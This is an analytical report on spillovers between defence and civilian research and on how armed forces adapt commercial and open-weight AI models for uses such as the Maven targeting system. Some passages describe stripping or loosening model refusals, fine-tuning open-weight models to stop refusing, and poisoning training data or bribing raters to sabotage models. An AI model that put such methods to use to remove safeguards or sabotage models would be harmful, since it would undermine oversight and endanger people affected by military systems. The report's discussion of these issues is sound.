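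The NSF is easier to imagine in DARPA's place, since it was already funding computing. But its peer reviewers favoured individual researchers over large teams, and in the 1960s it did not support whole research centres as DARPA did. With a bigger budget and different rules, it might have produced much the same technology. We can't tell from the history, because nobody ran the two systems side by side with equal budgets.

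Military funding may also have shaped the research in ways that a list of civilian products would miss. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of the Pentagon's calls for AI proposals, argues that the term "basic research" helps academics avoid seeing their work as serving lethal ends, while still enlisting them in a military agenda. According to the study, researchers' promises also shape what the military asks for. DARPA's record gives the argument some support. In the 1970s the agency moved money from robotics to research tied to military missions, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had invested heavily in robots. Researchers followed DARPA's priorities even where the eventual products were civilian.

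For its chapter on AI, the National Research Council relied mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, many of which had depended on DARPA funding. This is a reason to discount its praise for the agency somewhat, but its evidence that military-funded work reached civilian markets is solid, because the products and companies existed.

These cases show that military money can produce civilian technology, but not how often defence research reaches civilians or whether civilian research does so more often. Answering those questions requires comparing many projects, as statistical studies of spillovers try to do.

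The National Research Council published its history in 1999, long before today's generative models. Funding notes in research papers, which list the organisations that supported the work, are the natural place to trace who paid for the ideas behind those models. A note naming a defence agency would show only that the agency funded the work.

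## How much knowledge spills over between civilian and military research?

Economists have tried to measure how much knowledge passes between military and civilian research across many projects, not just famous ones such as DARPA's. Some study how an economy's productivity changes after the government raises or cuts its research budget. Others count how often patents and papers cite earlier work.

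A spillover is knowledge or benefit that reaches people other than those who paid for the research. Spin-off is the reuse of military work in civilian products, and spin-in is the reuse of civilian work in military ones.

### Research budgets and productivity

Congress may increase research budgets to fight a recession, or because a new technology already looks promising. So anyone who simply compared years of high and low spending might credit the research budget with growth that had other causes.

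Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to avoid this by using presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to work out why Congress had made each large budget change. Across the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, they found 257 cases between 1947 and 2019 in which an agency's research money rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% in a year, after inflation. They set aside 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or matching Soviet missiles. Fieldhouse and Mertens then tracked productivity for 15 years after the changes, controlling for earlier productivity, existing research spending and share prices in high-tech industries.

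After an increase in nondefence R&D funding, productivity changed little for several years, then rose slowly. After 15 years, it was about 0.2% higher for every 1% added to the government's R&D capital, the accumulated value of its past research after depreciation. Some of this gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. Without that part, the gain was about 0.11%.

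Government R&D capital is worth about 6% of a year's national output, so if 1% more of it raises output by 0.11%, an extra dollar produces about 0.11 ÷ 0.06, or roughly $1.80, of additional output a year. Depending on the method, the return on nondefence research is between 140% and 210% a year, before subtracting depreciation of about 16%. Fieldhouse and Mertens compare this with estimates of 55% for private research and 12.4% for public infrastructure.

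The results for defence were much less clear. Productivity rose between the second and eighth years after a funding increase, then fell, though the fall was generally not statistically significant. The estimated direct effect ranged from -0.13 to 0.20 across versions of the calculation, and Fieldhouse and Mertens say they cannot tell whether it is positive or negative.

The nondefence result depends partly on NASA, which received most of the additional nondefence money. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the estimate was almost the same but less precise. When they also estimated the effect of defence research separately, they could no longer rule out a nondefence effect of zero. NASA is a civilian agency, but the United States created it in response to Sputnik and expanded it fastest during the space race. Some of the best evidence on the effects of civilian research therefore comes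 from a programme that Congress funded because of military and political rivalry.

### Does defence research draw in private research?

Defence research looks more productive in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025). The paper examines whether government research money replaces private research or encourages more of it, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms.

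Here too, governments might favour industries that were going to invest more anyway. To deal with this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research as an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect private research only through its effect on government funding. This is reasonable because defence budgets depend heavily on wars and rivalries between states, which usually have little to do with whether, say, a country's chemical firms are about to expand their laboratories.

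"The Intellectual Spoils of War? Defense R&D, Productivity, and International Spillovers" found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led firms to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. The additional private research raised productivity. Firms in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

*Technological Impacts of the 1980s US Defense Build-Up* (Draca, 2013) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Draca studied publicly listed American companies from 1966 to 2003, mainly using the shifts in military purchasing under President Reagan. When a company's defence contracts grew by 10%, its patenting and research spending grew by about 0.7%. A smaller effect is not surprising, because those contracts covered goods and services as well as research.

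### Why the estimates differ

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable long-term gain from defence research, while Moretti and colleagues found a clear one. Both can be right, partly because they measured different things. Moretti and colleagues measured private research, and the productivity gains from it, in the industries and firms that received the money. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity across the whole American business sector, which also includes any losses elsewhere. For example, if a defence contract lets an aerospace company hire engineers from a medical equipment company, the aerospace company's research goes up and the medical company's may go down.

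Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that defence money draws in private research for a while. About five years after an increase, private R&D capital was up by as much as 85 cents for each additional dollar of defence R&D capital, compared with a peak of 20 cents for nondefence research. Later the effect reversed, and private R&D capital fell by as much as 88 cents, so a study covering only the first few years would miss the decline.

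Defence and nondefence funding also go to different stages of R&D. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research. The increase in basic research lasted. Some of the gap in productivity may therefore come from the difference in stage.

Secrecy is another likely cause, though it is harder to test. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that the military often classifies its research to keep an advantage, while civilian agencies help companies use theirs through dedicated offices and programmes such as NASA's Spinoff. Secrecy might only delay the benefits, in which case 15 years could be too short to see them. The ARPANET was running in 1970, but most households that use the internet got it more than 20 years later.

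Another, simpler explanation is that the American data cannot settle the question. In a calculation that used both kinds of budget change, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the effect of defence research at -0.07, with a plausible range from -0.27 to 0.40, and the effect of nondefence research at 0.10. Defence research could therefore reduce productivity, have no effect on it, or raise it several times as much as civilian research. They also cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), who found that increases in military spending raised American output and productivity in the long run because more of the government's money went to research.

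A legislator choosing between the two labels could conclude from this that nondefence research has had good returns on average, but the evidence doesn't justify concluding that defence research has not.

### The Air Force's open competitions

A reform at the US Air Force gives better evidence about how much depends on the way a programme is run. The Air Force awards research money to small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). Its officials traditionally specified what they wanted in detail, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, the Air Force also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need.

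*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of award that had the same funder and review process. None of the projects were secret, and both kinds of award appear as defence research on a budget table.

Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of Air Force awards by comparing companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force funds those ranked above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so if those just above it do much better afterwards, the award is the likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because evaluators try to choose the best companies, which might have done well without the award.

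The method fails if companies can influence which side of the cutoff they fall on. Howell and colleagues think this is extremely unlikely, because the evaluators don't set the cutoff. They also checked that companies on either side had similar characteristics before the competition. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

| Later outcome | Average for the sample (calculated) | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
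|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points | no positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points | no positive effect |
| Patent | about 11% | +8.9 points | no positive effect |
| Highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points | no positive effect |

Winning a conventional award did make a company more likely to win another SBIR award. Officials had worried for years about repeat winners, some of which rarely produced anything that the military used. Critics called these companies "SBIR mills".

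The open competitions also attracted different companies, which were younger, less likely to have had defence contracts and more often in places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues tested whether this explained the results. The difference remained when they controlled for a company's age, size and type of technology. It also remained when they looked only at the 507 companies that applied to both kinds of competition, according to *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, their summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights. Even among the conventional competitions, awards in the less tightly specified ones led to more patenting.

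Howell and colleagues think the open competitions worked because companies could adapt what they were already developing for private customers. The Air Force learned about technology it did not know it needed, and the companies could show investors that a very large customer was interested.

But their measures of commercial success don't distinguish civilian products from military ones. Their example of a successful entrant is Anduril, a venture-backed maker of military hardware and software. It won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Such a company counts as a success for venture investment even if no civilian uses its products. The results show that open competitions produced more innovation, but they are weaker evidence that more of it reached civilians.

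The study is also limited to small awards to small companies, and its outcome data end in early 2023. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon for the research. Still, like the histories of DARPA's chip programmes, the comparison suggests that two programmes with the same military funder can have very different results because of their rules.

### Following patents

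Patents let researchers trace individual inventions instead of whole economies. Applicants have to cite earlier inventions that affect whether the new one is original. If a civilian patent cites a military one, researchers treat this as a sign of spin-off.

Most scholars expected military inventions to spread less than civilian ones. Governments restrict their export and keep some of them secret, armed forces ask for expensive features that other buyers don't want, and few companies can cope with military contracting rules. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, tested this on 17,735 inventions from the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents between 2006 and 2010, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. These organisations also patent civilian inventions, so Schmid could compare the two kinds within the same organisations.

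The 2,112 military patents received about 3% fewer later citations than comparable civilian ones, which could easily be due to chance. Without the American patents, the gap was about 10%, also not statistically significant. Schmid suggests that military money may go disproportionately to general-purpose technologies, which spread widely despite the barriers. He takes the idea from the economist Vernon Ruttan, whose examples include aircraft, computers, semiconductors and satellites.

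Schmid counted citations from all later patents, though, whether military or civilian. A missile patent cited only by other missile makers would score the same as one cited equally often by car makers. The result shows that military inventions are about as influential overall as civilian ones from the same organisations, but not that they influence civilian inventions as much.

Caviggioli and colleagues studied civilian patents that cited military inventions filed between 2002 and 2012. The share of these inventions that civilian patents cited fell over the period, and civilian citations tended to come later than military ones. The field that includes weapons and ammunition had some of the lowest and slowest civilian reuse, while inventions that covered a larger number of technical subjects were more likely to be reused. The first civilian reuse was usually in the invention's country of origin.

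The fall in civilian reuse fits with a decline in innovation among the big American defence contractors. Howell and colleagues measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by citations. On this measure, the contractors produced about 15% more than similar companies outside defence in 1976, but 15% less by 2019, or 40% less excluding their citations of one another's patents.

*Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2020) covers both spin-off and spin-in, using 106,181 patent applications that 71 of the world's largest arms-selling companies made between 2002 and 2011. Of these, 93.7% were for purely civilian inventions and 2.3% for purely military ones. Of the earlier patents that the companies cited, 96% were civilian.

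These percentages largely reflect which companies are in the sample, rather than how much arms makers rely on civilian knowledge. General Electric, Honeywell, Airbus's parent company, Hewlett Packard and NEC held more than half of the patents, and all of them sell a great deal to civilians. A civilian patent usually cites other civilian patents, so a sample full of civilian patents will produce mostly civilian citations, even if no knowledge passes between the sectors.

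In the same study, companies with more military patents per dollar of arms sales produced more patents with both civilian and military uses, and did more spin-off and spin-in. Having more civilian patents per dollar of civilian sales made no detectable difference to the number of patents with both uses. Companies that are good at military invention may be better at seeing how civilian technology could improve weapons and how military technology could improve civilian products.

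None of these patent studies sorted inventions by who paid for them. Acosta and colleagues relied on the technical codes that patent offices assign, mainly those for weapons and ammunition. Schmid used a commercial classification because the official weapons code covers things like an electronic dart game from Sega. Under either system, a speech recogniser that DARPA paid for would probably count as civilian. A new hunting rifle would probably count as military under the weapons code, even if the manufacturer paid for all the research. A government that labels research by its funder therefore cannot use these figures as its own spin-off rate.

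### AI patents

*Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) looked for AI moving between the civilian and military sectors in 5,365 European Union patents published between January 2008 and June 2018. It treated one patent class, for computing based on models such as neural networks, as civilian AI, and the classes for weapons and ammunition as military. Only 724 of the patents cited others, and none of their 2,438 citations linked an AI patent with a weapons patent in either direction.

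They then looked at German patents by company and found only three cases of a civilian company citing a defence company's AI patent, and one of a defence company citing another defence company's (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin). Most companies cited patents from their own sector or their own patents. The arms manufacturer Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that little AI passed between the civilian and military sectors, contrary to the common view that software moves easily from civilian to military use. Their evidence is thin. They counted AI using a single patent class, so a camera system with a neural network inside might have been missed. Their data stop in 2018, before companies began selling large language models. They also note that companies may keep their methods secret, that some military patents are secret, and that companies can rent machine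 learning as a service instead of inventing their own.

Schmid and colleagues also read 13 documents about AI projects at the Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both civilian and military business units. The military projects put more emphasis on accuracy and robustness, and the civilian ones on making the system's reasoning understandable to people. This part of the study suggests looking for spillovers inside such institutes, where knowledge can move between units when colleagues talk or a researcher changes project, without producing a patent citation.

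People also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, so Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2021) studied workers moving between defence and civilian employers as an alternative to studying patents.

### Computer vision and surveillance

Estimates of how much computer-vision research is linked to surveillance vary even more. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues traced research papers to the later patents that cited them and found that most of the papers with later patents were linked to surveillance. A Georgetown University estimate puts the share of computer-vision papers that concern surveillance at only 5% to 8%.

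The two figures measure different things. The Georgetown researchers classified papers by subject, such as recognising faces or counting people in a crowd, and calculated their figure as a share of all computer-vision papers. Kalluri and colleagues classified papers by what later inventors did with them, and calculated theirs as a share of only the papers that had later patents. They also defined surveillance broadly, to include technology that extracts data about people and their bodies.

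Suppose researchers publish 1,000 computer-vision papers, 60 of which are about surveillance tasks. The surveillance share by subject is 6%. Patents cite 200 of the 1,000 papers, and surveillance patents cite 120 of those 200, so the share by later use is 60% of the patent-cited papers. Most of the 120 might be about general problems, such as finding the edges of objects or training a network faster.

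Classifying papers by subject leaves out general methods, which may matter more to a surveillance company than a paper about crowds does. Classifying them by later use can count a paper as a source of surveillance technology because one patent mentions it in passing. It also leaves out papers that no patent mentions, which may be the majority.

Surveillance also has non-military uses. Police forces, shops and employers buy surveillance systems, and a camera that watches for falls in a care home extracts data about human bodies. Neither percentage therefore measures spin-in, but they do show how much the results depend on whether research is classified by its subject or by what others make of it. Official budget labels are closer to the Georgetown approach. A foundation model resembles one of the general methods in the example.

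### Reusing a whole model

Researchers can use citations to follow an idea from one invention to the next. Citations are less useful for tracking the spread of foundation models, because a military can use a finished model without inventing anything. An armed force that pays for access to a commercial model, or downloads an open-weight one, files no patent and cites no paper. Thousands of soldiers could use the model every day without creating any citations between civilian AI and weapons.

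A citation also gives little idea of how much the later inventor took. Two patents may cite the same paper on neural networks, one because the whole invention depends on it and the other because a lawyer wanted a complete list. The user of a foundation model gets everything the developer paid for in pretraining, including abilities nobody has tested for military purposes. The user also needs less expertise than a company that must understand an invention before adapting it.

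Some of this reuse is not a spillover in the economic sense. A defence ministry that pays the full commercial price for a model has bought a product. If it instead downloads an open-weight model whose training a science ministry funded, it benefits from research it didn't pay for, which is a clear case of spin-in. Counting military users would combine the two cases, and counting contracts would leave out the downloads.

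A different problem with the productivity studies is the long delay before gains can be measured. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the gains from nondefence research become clear 8 to 15 years after the funding. On that schedule, the effects of a budget passed in 2026 would become clear between about 2034 and 2041, by which time armed forces and hospitals would probably have replaced their foundation models several times.

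Measuring spin-in for foundation models requires knowing which models armed forces use, where they got them and how they changed them. Contract records provide some of this information for commercial models, but when an army runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it may be the only organisation that has it.

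## How does a civilian model become a military one?

An armed force that buys access to a commercial model gets software that can already write, translate and code. It then has to run the model on a network it trusts, connect it to military documents and software, settle what the model will refuse to do, and check that it works on military tasks. Sometimes it fine-tunes the model. Private investors usually pay for the pretraining, and the defence budget pays for most of the adaptation.

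Pretraining rarely needs military data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that developers train language models on web text, books and code, but often train computer-vision models on images from the field in which the models will be used. An armed force therefore gets a language model's general abilities by paying for access.

### Hosting on approved networks

The Pentagon assigns cloud systems an Impact Level based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 covers more highly classified material. Soldiers can't give a model secret documents until it runs on a system approved for secret data.

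GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, runs at Level 5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and xAI's Grok joined in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil much as a civilian company would, for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

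By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 used generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A senior official said that when the second Trump administration took office, only about 80,000 people were using generative AI, on in-house models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other organisations. The comparison favours commercial models, but some of the growth comes from managers' orders. One official told a reporter that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

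Deploying a model on classified networks takes more work. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to do so, through a partnership with the data company Palantir that began in November 2024. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, states that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their technology, which suggests that they bear some of the cost, though it gives no sums.

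The Pentagon has since shown that it can replace one model with another. After a dispute over contract limits, it ordered its staff and suppliers to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September, and that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had switched months earlier. Both claims come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had a reason to make the change sound easy. If he is right, most of what makes Maven military is outside the language model.

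### Connecting a model to military data

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested, and Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, using factors such as distance and fuel.

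Palantir later connected language models to Maven through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary English and get an answer based on uploaded documents or on objects that the vision models have found. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can find patterns in thousands of these detections and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. Another tool helps officials check which intelligence they may share with allies. None of this requires changing the model's parameters, because the military information stays in Palantir's software and reaches the model as part of each request.

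Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to targeting in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which included Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an optional addition. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and Claude's role was to help the other parts work together and make them easier to use.

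The two accounts are compatible if "the system" in the Washington Post's report means Maven as a whole. But even a convenient interface could matter. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, which CSIS took from a book about Project Maven.

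The Pentagon pays for this step. Its Chief Digital and AI Office has paid for the Maven licences, and the ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in 2025. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

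### Fine-tuning and its cost

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, for example by training it on intelligence questions paired with good answers. A military version of a model does not always require this. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it lists are chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, all of which a company can offer without retraining the model.

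Adapting a civilian model can take far less computing than pretraining it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used 82,432 processor-hours to pretrain the smallest version of its Llama model. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stanford researchers then fine-tuned that model to follow instructions, using eight processors of the same type for three hours, or 24 processor-hours. Pretraining therefore took about 3,400 times as much computing as fine-tuning. The Stanford team paid less than $100 for the computing and less than $500 to generate its 52,000 training examples.

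Military adaptation costs more than this, mostly for other reasons. Someone has to collect and label the examples, and may need a security clearance to do it. According to Lawfare, Project Maven began with a demonstration in which the Pentagon paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. Maven's contract ceiling is now more than $960 million. That ceiling covers years of software, licences and support, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that training a model can be a small part of the cost of a military system.

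Secrecy adds an expense that civilian users don't have. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal, which closely matches the $46 billion request for "sovereign AI infrastructure". Without secure computing like this, the Pentagon can connect a commercial model to secret documents but will struggle to train one on them.

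### Changing what the model refuses

A public chatbot may decline to help choose a bombing target. Developers produce such refusals by training the model to decline certain requests and by running separate programs, called filters or classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. Changing a filter is simpler than retraining because the model stays the same.

Companies have handled safety systems differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the company won't supply models without safety training and will run its own safety systems, including classifiers that it can update. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Only the developer controls a closed model's training and filters, so it has to do most of the work of changing them.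 The armed force may not know exactly which requests will fail until somebody makes them.

### Testing, and how the versions compare

A model's score on a public exam doesn't show whether it can read a damaged radio transcript or recognize that two reports describe the same convoy. Someone has to test it on such tasks, ideally comparing it with other models and with people working without it.

The Pentagon has published little about how it tests models. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had given no meaningful details of its testing and had offered only the number of users as evidence of success. She asked how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular use. The department may be keeping test results secret.

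In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. But the exercises mostly or entirely predate Claude's arrival on classified networks, so they show the value of Maven's map, combined data and computer vision, and provide little evidence about language models.

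Officials' comparisons of government and public versions are mixed. During the Pentagon's lawsuit with Anthropic, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official said, other software can't call the model, users can't build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and the model can't read an email inbox.

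The complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's claim in April that staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 of them. The official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. Either way, the complaint was about missing connections, which a better model wouldn't fix.

### Downloading a model instead

An armed force can download an open-weight model without a contract, fine-tune it on secret data and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't switch it off. A licence may forbid military use, but a foreign army has little reason to obey it.

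The best-known case is ChatBIT, a Chinese tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about military operations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules.

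ChatBIT's quality is uncertain. Its makers said it beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether the army used the tool. Meta's head of AI research called the amount of training data tiny. Fine-tuning on so few examples can teach a model the vocabulary and style of military answers, but is unlikely to make it much better at reasoning.

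China's armed forces have since turned to a domestic developer, DeepSeek, which also publishes its models' parameters. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Their claim doesn't show that the assessments were any good, and the procurement notices show that the military wants these products, not that it has working systems.

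American contractors use open models too. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir's defence software offered three that ran locally, from Google, the research group EleutherAI and the company Databricks, according to *Integrated AI*. The scenario was invented, so the demonstration doesn't show that soldiers used those models.

### The argument for keeping military systems separate

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models are the wrong basis for military systems. They think debate about AI and weapons has focused too much on whether models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces already use AI.

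Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models can link personal data collected for advertising or search to surveillance systems and target lists, including those of hostile states. The models' training text includes information about civilians that companies have scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and a model can retain some of it. An attacker can sometimes recover training data from a model's answers alone, and methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data can expose that data to further attacks. As a precedent, Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender and two other Israeli systems that used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza, although none of the three is a foundation model.

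They also argue that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack. An enemy could plant misleading text on websites that developers will use for training, or bribe one of the many workers who rate a model's answers. Military engineers normally guard against this through traceability, a record of where every component came from and who worked on it. Commercial developers can't supply such a record for billions of web pages.

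Khlaaf and colleagues propose removing personal data from training sets and extending limits on the sale of personal data to cover models trained on it. They also suggest that governments may need to insulate military systems from commercial models, and should study whether military-only models would be more accurate and secure. They concede that a military-only model could still make mistakes and leak its training data.

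The security argument is stronger than the one about targeting. A target list needs to show where someone is now, and a model that finished training months ago doesn't contain that information. In one of the paper's own examples, someone combined facial recognition with a language model to identify strangers. The personal details came from web pages that the face search had found, and the model only read them quickly. Removing personal data from its training would not have prevented this, and a military-only model could do the same with location data bought from a broker.

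### The case for commercial models

The argument for relying on commercial models is mainly about money and speed. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on the most advanced models, and a government starting from scratch would have to match a good part of that spending to keep up. Michael pointed out that the leading company can change every month. A buyer can switch to the new leader without having to train another model, as the owner of a military-only model would.

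CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* makes a related case for open-weight models. The Pentagon could run them on its own computers, and several contractors could compete to maintain them, because each could inspect and retune the parameters. Only the developer can do that with a closed model. More outsiders can also look for flaws in an open-weight model. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends that the Pentagon measure the effect on costs.

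Much of the insulation that *Mind the Gap* calls for is possible without a new model. An army can protect its secrets by running a separate copy of an existing model on an isolated network and keeping whatever the copy learns from secret data there. But the copy inherits any sabotage from pretraining, which only control over the original training data would address. Whether this risk justifies a military-only model depends on how likely sabotage is and how well testing can catch it, and neither is known.

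### What only the military needs

Some parts of a military system have no commercial supplier. The armed forces need models that can interpret radar, intercepted signals and drone video, and much of the training data is secret. Their sensors often use incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

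The data also has to be current. In the Iran war, an American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Defense One reported that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that US intelligence had apparently missed its separation from the base between 2013 and 2016. A better language model would not have corrected the outdated record. Defense One blames the speed of the process, which left planners too little time to check. The record could have misled slower planners too, but they would have had more chances to notice the error.

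Models are harder to make reliable in war, because the enemy is trying to deceive them. A model that reads hospital scans also makes mistakes, but patients don't usually try to cause them. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise a company that advertised software for writing targeting reports from public sources such as social media, where armies deliberately spread false information.

The last part is the connection to weapons. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir can automate parts of its software so that a person approves a target and the system passes the order from sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet. OpenAI says it won't put its models on devices in the field, where they might control autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost contact with its base can't use OpenAI's cloud service,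 so the military has to find or build a smaller model that runs on board.

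## What do the AI labs' defence contracts buy?

An armed force that wants a leading commercial model has to agree terms with the company that owns it. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Eight months later, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company for refusing to allow two uses of its model.

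### Four prototype deals

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June, a month before the others. The award is an other transaction agreement, which agencies use to reach companies that would find an ordinary federal contract too slow or burdensome. *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI as exempt from federal cost accounting standards and from submitting a subcontracting plan.

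Under this kind of agreement, the Pentagon pays for a prototype. If the company won the work in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the company a production contract, which may be larger, without a new competition.

The two parties described OpenAI's work differently. The Pentagon's announcement mentioned "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI wrote about improving health care for service members and their families, simplifying how officials look at purchasing data, and defending networks. Both descriptions can be accurate, since one model can do all of these things, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's could have mistaken the contract for an office software project.

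More details came out in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the records with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". The Pentagon later added more items to its order, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

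### Advice as well as software

The agreements also cover an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how well their models perform, and predict what future models will do. Google also agreed to explain how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use. Staff from all four companies were to join military officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

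The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who has criticised the use of commercial models in military systems, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has a good reason to ask the companies, because nobody else knows as much about the next generation of models. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if officials rely on the companies' forecasts without getting independent ones.

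The exchange could also affect the models. The parties hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refining only the military versions would be ordinary adaptation, but if the companies use what they learn to improve their general models, hospitals and schools would get some of the benefit as a small spin-off from the defence contract.

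Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, sees the terms as proof that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The agreements do show close cooperation, but they are weaker evidence about targeting, because a contract records what the parties planned rather than what engineers built.

### How much is the money worth to the companies?

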